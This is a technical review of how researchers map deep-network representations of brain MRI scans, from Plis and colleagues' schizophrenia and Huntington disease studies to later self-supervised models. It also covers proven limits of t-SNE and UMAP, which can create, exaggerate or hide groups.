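
Gravel and Elser avoid such traps by combining the steps in an update called the difference map. *Divide & Concur and Difference-Map BP Decoders for LDPC Codes* (2010), a paper on error-correcting codes, explains it as an overshoot followed by a correction. In the example, the program makes the divide step twice as large, which takes the replicas to 4 and 0. It averages them, which gives 2 and 2, and then subtracts the original changes of +1 and −1. The replicas end up at 1 and 3, so the next attempt starts away from the trap. Plis and colleagues write the general update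 as

*x*_c = *P*_c((1 + 1/*β*) *P*_d(*x*) − *x*/*β*)

*x*_d = *P*_d((1 − 1/*β*) *P*_c(*x*) + *x*/*β*)

new *x* = *x* + *β*(*x*_c − *x*_d)

where *x* stands for the positions of all the replicas, *P*_d is the divide step, *P*_c is the concur step, and the user chooses *β*. With *β* = 1 the formulas give exactly the moves in the example.

The team first tried stricter constraints, requiring either that neighbours be at exactly the right distances or that each dot have exactly the right neighbours, but the dots often swung back and forth without settling. The softer pull settled and gave the most interpretable maps on the tuning data, which did not include brain scans. Leaving the scans out was sensible because it kept the team from picking whichever rule made them look best.

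The choice of *k* mostly affected the shape of the groups rather than whether they separated. Small values stretched the groups, in extreme cases into rays, and large values made them rounder.

Plis and colleagues also claim that, because the method is deterministic, the map does not depend on where the dots start. But a deterministic program is only guaranteed to give the same result when it begins from the same start. Gravel and Elser ran their own deterministic solver from up to 400 random starts for each disk-packing problem, which they would have had no reason to do if the start made no difference.

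The rule pulls neighbours together, but the published description does not include a force that pushes other dots apart, like the one in t-SNE. If no patient has a control among their nearest neighbours, and no control has a patient, nothing pulls the two groups towards each other. The width of the gap between them would then depend largely on where the dots started and when the program stopped, so a wider gap would not necessarily mean a larger difference between the representations.

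The team's best safeguard against crediting the network with groups created by the mapping method was to map the raw scans with the same method. If groups appear on the map of the representations but not on the map of the raw scans, the mapping method alone cannot explain them.

### The schizophrenia test

The schizophrenia scans came from four earlier studies in Maryland, Pittsburgh and London. They covered 198 patients and 191 matched controls, and all the sites used the same scanner model and settings. The team reduced each scan to a grey-matter volume of 60,465 voxels. They gave the first two layers 50 units each because larger RBMs, with up to 512 units, had used only about 50 features. The third layer had 100 units.

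For the journal version, the team divided the 389 people into ten groups. They trained a network on nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. They did this for networks with one, two and three hidden layers. Each time, they gave the top layer's activations to three classifiers: a nearest-neighbour classifier; a support vector machine (SVM), which can draw a curved boundary between the classes; and logistic regression, which draws a flat one.

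The study reported F-scores. The F-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predicted patients who really are patients and recall is the share of patients whom the classifier finds. The values after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Input to the classifier | SVM | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | 0.68 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.61 ± 0.11 |
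| One-layer network | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.15 |
| Two-layer network | 0.62 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.12 | 0.58 ± 0.16 |
| Three-layer network | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 0.91 ± 0.14 | 0.90 ± 0.16 |

The paper's text describes a slight improvement from one layer to two and a large one from two to three. But in the table, only the nearest-neighbour score rises at the second layer, and the other two fall. All three rise sharply at the third layer.

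The nearest-neighbour score of 0.90 is the most important result for the closeness claim. It shows that people left out of training usually landed near others with the same diagnosis, and it doesn't depend on a map. Plis and colleagues similarly suggested that the network may be rearranging the data so that each diagnosis forms a neighbourhood.

The spread of the three-layer scores is unusually large. Each test group had about 39 people, so the score of a classifier that was consistently right 90% of the time should vary by only about 0.05 between groups. The actual spread was about three times that, which suggests that training worked very well for some groups and poorly for others. The improvement remains even with this spread, because the rise of 0.22 over the SVM's score on raw scans is about five standard errors. But the spread is part of the result, and later accounts can omit it. *Comparison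 of Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for Autism Detection* (2023) leaves it out and reports the F-scores as classification accuracies, 90% against 68% for raw data.

The SVM's F-score of 0.68 ± 0.01 on raw scans may be a poor baseline. A classifier that called everyone a patient would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.51, which gives an F-score of 0.67 or 0.68 in every test group. If the team calculated F-scores for the patient class alone, the SVM may have learned nothing from the raw scans. Logistic regression, with 0.63 ± 0.09, is probably a more informative comparison.

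It is also unclear why the third layer helped so much. That layer receives only the second layer's 50 activations, so it cannot add information about the scan. Fine-tuning the deeper network may have also improved the first two layers, or the third layer may have rearranged information that the classifiers had been unable to use. The published settings make this harder to work out because they list a fine-tuning rate of 0.00000001 for the third layer, compared with 0.01 for the first. At such a low rate, the labels would hardly change the third layer's weights.

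### What the schizophrenia maps added

For the maps, the team trained networks on scans from 335 people and held out the other 54. They drew one map of the raw scans and one for each network depth, using the same number of training updates at every depth. Colours marked each person's diagnosis and whether they had been in the training set. The team reported that patients and controls moved further apart with each added layer, and that the held-out patients and controls also separated more with depth.

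The caption describes the classes as separable after one layer, but one-layer networks gave a nearest-neighbour score of 0.55 for people left out of training, lower than the 0.61 for raw scans. The discrepancy is probably because about 86% of the dots on the map represent people the network had trained on. A network can learn to separate people whose diagnoses it was given, and so produce two groups on the map, without learning anything that applies to new people.

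The 54 held-out dots are therefore the ones that matter. Each is pulled towards the scans nearest to it in the representation, most of which are training scans, so the map works roughly like a nearest-neighbour classifier that the reader scores by eye. Plis and colleagues did not count how many held-out people ended up in the wrong group. In the preprint, they described the separation of these people as increased "although not perfect", but they left out that qualification in the journal version.

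The two versions also show that the maps were only loosely related to the scores. In the preprint, the training accuracies were 82%, 87% and 86.5% for one, two and three layers. The team then trained classifiers on half of all 389 people and tested them on the other half, although the networks had already trained on 335 of those people. From these scores they concluded that layers beyond the second had no effect, but they then cited the maps as a sign that the third layer was still useful.

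For the journal version, the researchers trained new networks for each test group, which removed the overlap between training and testing. All the improvement in scores now appeared to come from the third layer, yet the description of the maps barely changed. The maps may have picked up a real effect that the first set of scores missed. But the same interpretation of the maps accompanied two very different patterns of scores, so it was not a strong test of either.

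For the schizophrenia maps, the journal version gives *k*, the number of neighbours, as 160 in the text but 50 in the caption, as the preprint's caption did. With 389 people, 160 neighbours are about 41% of the others and 50 are about 13%. Plis and colleagues give the rule's being local as a reason for confidence in the maps, but a rule that pulls each person towards two-fifths of the sample is hardly local. They also say the choice of *k* affects shape more than separation, so the discrepancy probably doesn't change whether two groups appear.

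### The Huntington test

The second test was whether a deep network could help with discovery. The scans came from PREDICT-HD, a study that looks for the earliest changes in people who carry the mutation for Huntington disease. The team used 3,500 scans, 2,641 from people they call patients and 859 from controls. This collection was much more varied than the schizophrenia data, with scans from 32 sites, three scanner manufacturers and two magnetic field strengths.

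Plis and colleagues trained a network with the same three layers on all 3,500 scans, using only patient or control as the label during fine-tuning. They then mapped the 100 activations of the top layer, with *k* = 160, and coloured the patients by disease severity, from yellow (low) through orange to red (high). They note in a footnote that the mapping method received no labels.

The patients formed a spectrum ordered by severity. Neither t-SNE nor the team's own method showed this spectrum, or even separated patients from controls, when applied to the raw scans. Plis and colleagues concluded that a deep network combined with their map can "reveal hidden relations in data".

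Most of these patients were probably not ill in the ordinary sense. *Association between Age and Striatal Volume Stratified by CAG Repeat Length* describes 720 PREDICT-HD participants who had the mutation but, when they enrolled, had not been diagnosed with the movement problems that define the disease. The 206 controls each had a parent with Huntington disease but had not inherited the mutation. A gradient within this range would be more useful than one between healthy people and people with advanced disease, because the early stages are harder for doctors to see.

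The 3,500 scans also came from fewer than 3,500 people. *Clinical and Biomarker Changes in Premanifest Huntington Disease Show Trial Feasibility*, which covers a decade of PREDICT-HD, lists 1,314 participants. *A Fully-Automated Subcortical and Ventricular Shape Generation Pipeline* describes the study's repeated visits, which included brain scans. If the numbers are comparable, each person contributed between two and three scans on average. Repeat scans of one brain are likely to have similar severity and to be close together on the map, which may account for some of the map's order.

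### What could produce a severity gradient

The separation of patients from controls on the Huntington map is weak evidence, because the network trained on every scan shown there and could have memorised the labels. The severity gradient is harder to dismiss, because the network never received severity labels.

A simpler explanation is that the network gives patients with more tissue loss a higher probability of being patients. A network with two classes combines its top-layer activations *h*ᵢ into a single score, *z* = Σ *u*ᵢ*h*ᵢ + *c*, where *u*ᵢ are weights and *c* is a constant. It calculates the probability that the scan belongs to a patient as 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Suppose tissue loss is 0 in controls and 1, 2 and 3 in patients with low, medium and high severity, and training produces *z* = 4 × loss − 2.

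| Group | Tissue loss | Score *z* | Probability of "patient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Low severity | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Medium severity | 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| High severity | 3 | 10 | 0.99995 |

This network only has to learn that tissue loss distinguishes patients from controls for its scores to rank the patients by severity. Scans with different scores must have different representations, because the score is calculated from the representation. A map could therefore show a spectrum even if the network had learned nothing about how the disease progresses.

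Tissue loss in Huntington disease could plausibly work this way. *Volumetric MRI-Based Biomarkers in Huntington's Disease*, a review, describes an early PREDICT-HD analysis in which the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, predicted with 100% accuracy who would receive a motor diagnosis within two years. In another study, TRACK-HD, adding a pattern of grey matter mainly in the lower caudate raised accuracy in predicting motor decline over four years from 75% to 88%. A network that did little more than measure the caudate would probably rank many patients by severity.

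Training did not have to produce this gradient, though. In the example, moving from medium to high severity changes the probability by only about 0.002, so keeping those patients apart barely helps training. A network could pack all the patients into one tight group and classify them just as well. The map suggests that this network did not, which is a real finding about its representation.

Age may also contribute. Plis and colleagues do not name their measure of severity, but PREDICT-HD researchers often divide mutation carriers into low, medium and high groups with a formula based on age. The mutation is an overlong run of a repeated DNA sequence called CAG, and longer runs usually bring the disease on earlier. *Clinical and Biomarker Changes* gives the formula as

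score = age × (number of CAG repeats − 33.66)

with scores below 290 counted as low and scores above 368 as high. A person with 42 repeats has a score of about 250 at age 30, 334 at 40 and 417 at 50, and so passes from low to high simply by getting older. The average ages of the three groups were 35, 42 and 45. If the colours on the map came from this formula, a map that sorted patients by age would also appear to sort them by severity.

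The controls' ages complicate this explanation but do not rule it out. In *Patterns of Co-Occurring Gray Matter Concentration Loss across the Huntington Disease Prodrome*, another PREDICT-HD analysis, the controls were 46 years old on average, about the same as the high group and well above the low group's 35. A network therefore could not pick out patients by treating older brains as diseased. But it could have recognised many low-severity patients by their younger brains and high-severity patients by their tissue loss, which could also produce a spectrum from low to high.

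The failure of the raw-data maps does not rule out either explanation. Distances between raw scans add up differences over all 60,465 voxels, most of which have little to do with the disease. Suppose two healthy people differ by about 1 unit in every voxel, so that their squared distance is about 60,465. If disease adds a shift of 1 unit in 600 voxels, unrelated to those differences, the squared distance grows by about 600, or 1%, and the distance by only 0.5%. A map based on those distances is unlikely to show the disease, even though a researcher who measured the right 600 voxels would find it easily. Training on diagnoses increases the weight of such voxels, which is enough to explain why the spectrum appeared only after training. Plis and colleagues did not report results from an untrained network, which would have been another useful comparison.

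### What the gradient still supports

A classification score could not have revealed the severity result that the map showed, because a two-class score would have been the same whether the patients formed a spectrum or a single clump. The team coloured the dots by severity, which the network had not been trained on, to check for structure that the labels did not directly encode. The result supports the limited claim that, among these training scans, patients of similar severity tended to have similar representations.

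The strength of the trend along the severity spectrum is unknown because the team reported no number for it. They could have estimated each patient's severity from the patients with the nearest representations, as Pang and colleagues later did for age, and reported the average error. The 2014 team also used *k* = 160, which they said stretched the groups on the larger data set. A long, thin group makes even a modest trend easy to see, although stretching alone does not put patients in order of severity.

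The result gives less support to the idea that a map can reveal something new. The team already knew the severity of the patients' disease and found the spectrum by colouring the map with it. Without those colours, a reader would have seen an elongated group of patients and still had to work out whether its length reflected severity, age, site or something else.

A stronger test would be to train the network on some participants and examine the rest, keeping all of each person's scans in the same group. The researchers could then compare patients of the same age and caudate volume, and check whether those with similar severity were closer together than those with different severity. If they were, the network would have learned something about severity beyond those two measurements.

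## What have later studies concluded from maps of brain-scan representations?

In 2013, Brosch and Tam used a deep belief network to find a manifold, a smooth surface with few dimensions, in brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of ageing and dementia. Jaiswal, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Unsupervised Deep Representation Learning for Brain Structure*, argued that such networks could not be trained end to end, which limited how far they could scale. They instead used autoencoders, which compress each scan into a short list of numbers and learn by rebuilding the scan from that list.

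Large brain-scan networks now often learn without diagnoses, as autoencoders can, and this changes what a map of their representations can show.

### Networks that never see a diagnosis

In self-supervised training, the training targets come from the scans. A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives a scan with most of its blocks hidden and learns to fill in the missing voxel intensities. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also receives a partly hidden scan, but it predicts a representation of the hidden blocks instead of their intensities. A second copy of the network, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, produces the target representation.

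Contrastive training compares scans with one another. The program makes two altered versions of each scan, for instance by cropping it in two places, and calculates the cosine similarity *a* between representations. For scan *i*, the loss is

−log [exp(*a*ᵢᵢ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ᵢⱼ / *τ*)]

Here *a*ᵢᵢ is the similarity between the two versions of scan *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between one version of scan *i* and the other version of scan *j*. The sum runs over the scans in the current batch, and *τ* is a small constant. If *τ* = 0.07, *a*ᵢᵢ = 0.9 and the batch contains only one other scan, the loss is 0.06 when that scan's similarity is 0.7 and 0.69 when it is 0.9. Training therefore most strongly separates each scan from other people's scans that look almost the same.

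Researchers at Mass General Brigham trained BrainIAC in this way on nearly 49,000 scans, according to Harvard's *New AI tool predicts brain age, dementia risk, cancer survival* (2026). Wu and colleagues' network, BrainDINO, learned from about 6.6 million single slices by matching its outputs for different crops of the same slice. The review *Transformers for fMRI analysis* gives BrainLM as a representative example for functional scans. BrainLM learned without labels from large collections such as UK Biobank, which has roughly 80,000 scans.

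If a map of a network trained without diagnoses groups scans by diagnosis, the diagnoses cannot have caused the grouping during training. Training on diagnoses can produce such groups, because the network's last layer has to put patients and controls on opposite sides of a boundary, and the loss keeps falling as they move away from it. Groups on the map then mostly show that training succeeded. If the scans were held out, the groups also show that the network's rule works for new people, but a classification score measures that more precisely.

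Groups in a self-supervised network are stronger evidence because the network was not trained to produce them. They suggest that the diagnosis, or something that goes with it such as age or site, accounts for much of the variation in the representations.

### The same networks before and after training on diagnoses

Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, mapped the same networks after pretraining and again after fine-tuning. They pretrained four networks without labels on 58,781 volumes from 8,769 people. Two were MAEs, one of them with an extra penalty for errors in fine detail. The other two were JEPAs, one of them with an extra term that keeps each unit's output varied and discourages units from duplicating one another. The team then fine-tuned each network to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition.

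To make the maps, they applied t-SNE to the 768 numbers that each network produced for each of 284 held-out ADNI scans, then coloured the dots by diagnosis. The two colours were thoroughly mixed before fine-tuning and formed separate clumps afterwards.

The team also reported silhouette scores. A scan's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to scans with the same diagnosis and *b* is its average distance to scans with the other diagnosis. The average silhouette is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for mixed ones.

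| Network | Representation, before | Representation, after | Map, before | Map, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.008 | 0.81 | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| MAE with fine-detail penalty | 0.011 | 0.92 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| JEPA | 0.004 | 0.79 | 0.025 | 0.63 |
| JEPA with varied units | 0.005 | 0.81 | 0.016 | 0.69 |

Almost all the grouping appeared during fine-tuning. Ergün and colleagues conclude that the choice of self-supervised task affects how the disease groups emerge at this stage, and they attribute the mixed maps to the absence of labels. They also found that fine-tuning generally changed later layers more than earlier ones, so a map of an early layer would probably show less grouping.

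The clean maps may also make the fine-tuned networks look better than they are. The team used a clustering program to split the representations into two clusters without using the labels, then compared the clusters with the diagnoses. For the best network, the agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. If the two diagnoses were equally common, that would put only about four of the 284 scans in the wrong cluster. But across five test groups, the same network's AUC averaged 0.945. The plain MAE, whose map has almost as high a silhouette, averaged 0.866 with a standard deviation of 0.130. The mapped scans were therefore probably easier than most, and a map of another test group could look much less tidy.

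The networks may have encoded the disease before fine-tuning despite their near-zero silhouette scores, because a probe can detect a property that barely affects the distances between scans. For example, if 768 units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and the disease shifts scans by 3 along one direction, a probe could reach an AUC of 0.98 even though the silhouette score is only 0.003.

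BrainDINO shows a milder version of this gap, with an AUC of 0.850 for the same two diagnoses. Wu and colleagues also tested whether similar scans shared a diagnosis. Giving each ADNI scan the diagnosis of the most similar scan from another person was right 64% of the time, and a vote among the 50 most similar scans was right 75% of the time. In the full data set, 62% of the scans with one of these two diagnoses came from people with normal cognition, so labelling every scan as normal would be right about as often as using the single most similar scan.

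### Maps coloured by age

Maps of self-supervised networks have shown clearer structure for age. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Neuro-JEPA, a network trained on 1.55 million scans from 282,693 patients. The scans used three MRI contrasts, which are settings that make different tissues and fluids stand out. For each contrast, the team mapped 600 scans from patients not in the training data. The network produces one list of numbers for each block of a scan, and the team averaged each scan's lists before applying t-SNE. Huang and colleagues conclude from the maps and their silhouette scores that Neuro-JEPA separated age groups better than the other pretrained networks they tested.

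The 600 patients fell into three equal groups, aged 0–24, 35–44 and 65 or over. Leaving out patients aged 25–34 and 45–64 makes the groups easier to separate on the map, because if a scan's position changed steadily with age, the gaps would split one continuous band into three. All the networks received the same scans, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the maps cannot show whether the representations contain distinct age groups.

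The age range also mattered in *Nonlinear latent representations of high-dimensional task-fMRI data*, a study of autoencoders trained on functional scans made while people performed tasks. Its UMAP map of UK Biobank participants showed a clear age continuum and good separation by sex. Its maps for the Human Connectome Project (HCP), a study of healthy young adults, clearly distinguished the tasks but not the participants' ages or sexes. The paper attributes this to the limited age range (22 to 37) and the small number of test participants (about 95 per model). Even a representation that followed age closely would show little age variation across so narrow a range.

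*BrainNorm* (2026) used a map to look for disease after correcting for age. The researchers subtracted a template of a normal brain of the same age from each person's whole-brain representation. They then mapped the remainders with UMAP, using colours for diagnosis and shades for age. They report that the points clustered by diagnosis and appeared to be ordered by age, which they take as a sign that the network retains information about normal ageing while separating disease from it. They describe the separation but give no score for it.

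But subtracting the template should have removed normal ageing. The order by age could have remained because the correction was incomplete, or the subtraction could have created it. Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 in everyone, while the template for that unit is 2 at age 40 and 4 at age 60. The remainders are 3 and 1, so they follow age even though the original activation did not. Such an error could also help separate diagnoses that affect people of different ages. The researchers also analysed possible confounders and concluded that scanner manufacturer, sex and magnetic field strength were unlikely to explain the layout.

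### Maps of twins and mental tasks

Mager and Hansen (2026), in *Contrastive Joint-Embedding Prediction for Representation Learning in Structural MRI*, tested whether a network's representations reflect which people are twins, a property that is unlikely to enter training by accident. They trained the network on scans of 2,286 healthy people, combining JEPA with contrastive training. For 138 pairs of identical twins and 79 pairs of fraternal twins, they kept one twin of each pair out of training. Their UMAP map shows each scan's global token, a list of 768 numbers that summarises the whole scan, with a line joining each pair of twins. They conclude that, apart from a few outliers, twins lie closer together than unrelated people.

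With the best representation, an identical twin's most similar scan belonged to the other twin 84% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. For fraternal twins the figure was about 17%, and only about 54% had their twin among the ten most similar people. Someone outside the pair was therefore usually closer than a fraternal twin. These scores are more informative than the map, where a line joins every pair and makes this hard to see. The difference between identical and fraternal twins also helps rule out shared age as the reason identical twins' scans are so similar, because fraternal twins are the same age too.

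The result depends on how the network was trained. JEPA alone found the identical twin 26% of the time, and contrastive training alone did so 78% of the time. Contrastive training teaches a network to recognise a person from different crops of a scan, so it makes sense that an identical twin would be a near match. If both twins had been in the training set, the same loss would have pushed them apart. Another table in the paper gives the complete design only 40%, apparently from a different training run, so its 84% score may be sensitive to training details.

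Maps of functional scans can also show where a representation fails to separate mental states. *Whole-brain Transferable Representations from Large-Scale fMRI Data Improve Task-Evoked Brain Activity Decoding* (2025) describes a network trained without labels on the seven HCP tasks. On its UMAP maps, each dot is one mental state of one person, coloured by what the person was doing. Arithmetic and listening to stories separated fairly well, as did fearful and neutral conditions, but winning and losing in a gambling task did not.

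The researchers suggest that the harder tasks involve several mental processes at once and produce more varied brain activity. They call the assessment qualitative. They could easily add a number, such as the share of dots whose nearest neighbour from another person has the same colour.

### Which checks accompany the maps

The table below lists four checks that help a reader judge a map. A dash means the map's description does not mention the check. The table includes the 2014 study by Plis and colleagues for comparison, and it is the only study listed with a map of the raw scans.

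| Study | Held-out scans | Map of raw scans | Map of an untrained network | Colouring by site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plis and colleagues | 54 of 389 people for schizophrenia, none for Huntington disease | Yes | — | — |
| Ergün and colleagues | Yes | — | — | — |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | — | — | — |
| Mager and Hansen | One twin of each pair | — | — | — |
| *BrainNorm* | — | — | — | Separate analysis of scanner manufacturer and field strength |
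| *Whole-brain Transferable Representations from Large-Scale fMRI Data Improve Task-Evoked Brain Activity Decoding* | — | — | — | — |
| *Nonlinear latent representations of high-dimensional task-fMRI data* | Yes, for HCP | — | — | — |

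## Can a map show groups that the representation does not have?

A t-SNE map can show two perfectly separate groups even when the groups barely differ in the representation. Mathematicians have proved this, and that t-SNE shows groups that are compact and well separated in the representation. t-SNE can also hide real groups and place extreme scans among ordinary ones. Brain-scan studies still usually treat groups on a map as groups in the representation.

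### Groups that t-SNE must show

The first guarantee concerns early exaggeration, the opening part of a run, when the program strengthens the attraction between neighbours. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) assumed that the data fall into clusters and that *p*ᵢⱼ, the degree to which t-SNE treats two points as neighbours, is at least 1/(10*nm*) for every pair within a cluster. Here *n* is the number of points and *m* is the size of the cluster. They proved that the dots of each cluster then draw together exponentially fast until they fill only a small patch. The patch is smaller when the cluster has weaker links to other clusters.

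Two clusters could still shrink into the same patch. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start but did not rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out under stricter conditions. Distances within a cluster must be similar, which makes the cluster roughly a ball, and squared distances between clusters must exceed those within them by a margin that grows with log *n*. With high probability, every cluster is then visible on the map, meaning that each dot is at least twice as far from any dot outside its cluster as from any dot inside it.

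Clusters can meet these conditions even when their centres are close together relative to the clusters' size. In *d* dimensions, the points of a standard round cloud lie about √*d* from its centre. Arora and colleagues showed that t-SNE can separate two such clouds when their centres are only about *d*^¼ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a representation of 768 numbers, √*d* is about 28 and *d*^¼ is about 5.

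Real data often do not meet the conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked Linderman and Steinerberger's assumption on two standard test collections of images. It failed for 23% of the pairs within clusters in one collection and 48% in the other. The assumption also failed for a set of handwritten digits, a kind of data that t-SNE separates well, so a map can succeed without the guarantee. The assumption usually fails because clusters are long or curved, so that members at opposite ends are not neighbours. Patients spread along a spectrum of severity would form such a cluster.

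Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem also applies only if the exaggeration factor multiplied by the step size is at most about nine-tenths of the number of points. The settings they describe as standard, an exaggeration factor of 12 and a step size of 200, give 2,400, so a study with fewer than about 2,700 scans would need smaller steps for the theorem to apply. Both guarantees describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, and the program keeps moving the dots after that. In experiments reported in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026), the finished map differed significantly from the one at the end of that phase.

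### The same map from much weaker groups

Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of the groups in the data cannot be worked out from a t-SNE map. The reason is visible in the formula for the neighbour probabilities. If we add a constant *C* to every squared distance, each exponential becomes

exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2*σ*²) = exp(−*C* / 2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

The first factor is the same for every neighbour, so it cancels from the numerator and the sum in the denominator. The probabilities and their perplexity stay the same, so the program finds the same width *σ*. Here is the earlier example of scan A and its three neighbours, with 2*σ*² equal to 1 and *C* equal to 100.

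| Scan | Squared distance from A | With 100 added | Distance before | Distance after | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 101 | 1.00 | 10.05 | 0.71 |
| C | 2 | 102 | 1.41 | 10.10 | 0.26 |
| D | 4 | 104 | 2.00 | 10.20 | 0.04 |

At first, D is twice as far from A as B is. After the change, D is only about 1.01 times as far, but t-SNE receives exactly the same probabilities, so it can draw the same maps.

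Individual peculiarities unrelated to the disease could add roughly such a constant, by making everyone about equally different from everyone else. Suppose each scan also activated one unit of its own, which no other scan activates, to a level of about 7.07. Any two scans would then differ by 7.07 in two units, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

The silhouette score measures how much weaker the groups become. It compares a scan's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the closest other group. If all distances are 1 within groups and 2 between them, the silhouette is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette falls to about 0.015.

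Bergam and colleagues prove that any data set whose groups have a positive silhouette can be replaced by one with any smaller positive silhouette without changing the possible t-SNE maps at any perplexity. Even a map with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0.

They also built such an impostor from real data on 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances, added 1 to each, and calculated a new set of points with the resulting distances. The t-SNE maps of the two data sets were nearly indistinguishable, although the impostor's groups were far weaker. UMAP also drew similar groups for both but arranged them differently. A related cancellation occurs in UMAP because it subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour from that point's other distances before calculating its weights.

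The impostor still has some group structure. Adding a constant leaves the order of the distances unchanged, so every cell keeps the same nearest neighbours, and a vote among them would be just as accurate. But the constant changes how large the differences between distances are relative to the distances themselves. If a map shows patients and controls as two separate clusters, the disease may dominate the representation, with patients twice as far from controls as from one another. Or patients may be only 1.5% further from controls than from one another, with individual differences making up nearly all the distance. In the second case, a small change in the scanner or the preprocessing could reorder the neighbours and make the clusters disappear.

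Analysts can check which case they have by calculating the silhouette score on the representation itself. Ergün and colleagues did this for their fine-tuned networks and got slightly higher scores than on the maps, so those maps did not exaggerate the separation.

Running PCA before t-SNE gives only partial protection. Making all the distances nearly equal takes many dimensions, and PCA discards most of those dimensions, so the cancellation is no longer exact. But when Bergam and colleagues ran PCA first on 1,000 artificial points in 100 dimensions, data sets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

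The same cancellation can be useful. Independent noise spread over many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes most of that amount. Bergam and colleagues mapped two clouds of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the map still showed two groups as the distances between points became almost equal. In real brains, neighbouring voxels vary together, so individual differences add more to some distances than to others, and their effect doesn't fully cancel.

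### Groups from a continuum, or from almost nothing

If all the scans were the same distance apart, all the *p* values would be equal. The ideal map would then make all the *q* values equal too, which is possible with more than three dots on a plane only if they all sit on the same spot. Li and Mossel prove that this single dot is the ideal t-SNE map of such data. They also prove that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the ideal map puts nearly all the dots in a tiny disc. An ideal map would therefore not show groups in data that has none.

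That result for the sphere assumes one fixed width *σ* for all points, but analysts normally fix the perplexity instead. If the perplexity is 30, the program shrinks each width until the scan has about 30 effective neighbours, even if those 30 are only slightly closer than the rest. Tiny differences can then determine the whole layout. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and produced very different maps by making carefully chosen changes of no more than 1% to the squared distances. Random noise would be unlikely to produce a chosen pattern, but a map of nearly equidistant scans is still fragile.

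A map can also split continuous data into pieces. In *FUnc-SNE* (2025), t-SNE maps of a sheet bent into an S tear in different places when the perplexity changes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) applied UMAP to a rolled-up sheet, and separate islands appeared at some settings for the number of neighbours. If patients form a continuum from mild to severe disease, a tear could look like a boundary between two subtypes.

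A similar problem arose in a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that the project drew criticism for a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race, on which the well-defined clusters were an artefact of the method. According to the same paper, redrawing the map is not a sufficient check, because although some data sets give different clusters from run to run, others give extremely stable maps that reflect noise.

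Colouring the points by labels that were not used in the training or the mapping is a better safeguard against false groups. If new people form two clusters that match their diagnoses, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who finds two clusters among patients with the same diagnosis and reports two subtypes has no independent labels to check them against.

### One scan can hide two groups

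t-SNE can also fail to show groups that are there, and a single added point can be enough. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points from two round clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. They then added one point at the average position of all 400, and the two groups disappeared. On a PCA map, the groups remained and the new point appeared between them.

The added point distorts the map so much because, in a space with many dimensions, the average is the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two points in the same group and 3 between points in different groups. The average of *n* such points then has a squared distance of 1 − 1/(2*n*) from each of them, which is just under 1, so it is the nearest neighbour of every point. It takes a large share of each point's neighbour probability from that point's own group, and the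 map gathers the dots around it.

Bergam and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which the perplexity is 1 and the added point receives all the probability. Data with a silhouette of 0.42 then have exactly the same possible maps as data with no groups. In experiments with ordinary perplexities, a single added point still hid the two groups among 1,000 and 5,000 artificial points. The researchers also tested 2,225 news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 points built from averages halved the map's silhouette for the articles' topics. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still change the shape of its groups.

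In a brain-scan study, the equivalent would be a scan whose representation is close to the average of all the others. An analyst might add one deliberately as a landmark on the map, for example a template made by averaging many brains. A blurred scan might also lack the details that distinguish people and so end up near the average. If the groups on a map disappear after such a scan is added, the analyst should try removing it before concluding that the network failed to separate patients from controls.

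### Extreme scans look ordinary

t-SNE also cannot draw a very unusual scan far from the others. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme a point is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and all the others by the greatest distance among those others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). This number has no upper limit in the data, but on a finished t-SNE map with many points it cannot exceed about 3.27. In their experiments it was seldom above 0.2.

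The limit arises because even the most remote scan has some neighbour probability, so its dot is always attracted to some of the others. If the dot were too far out, this attraction would exceed the repulsion and pull it back in.

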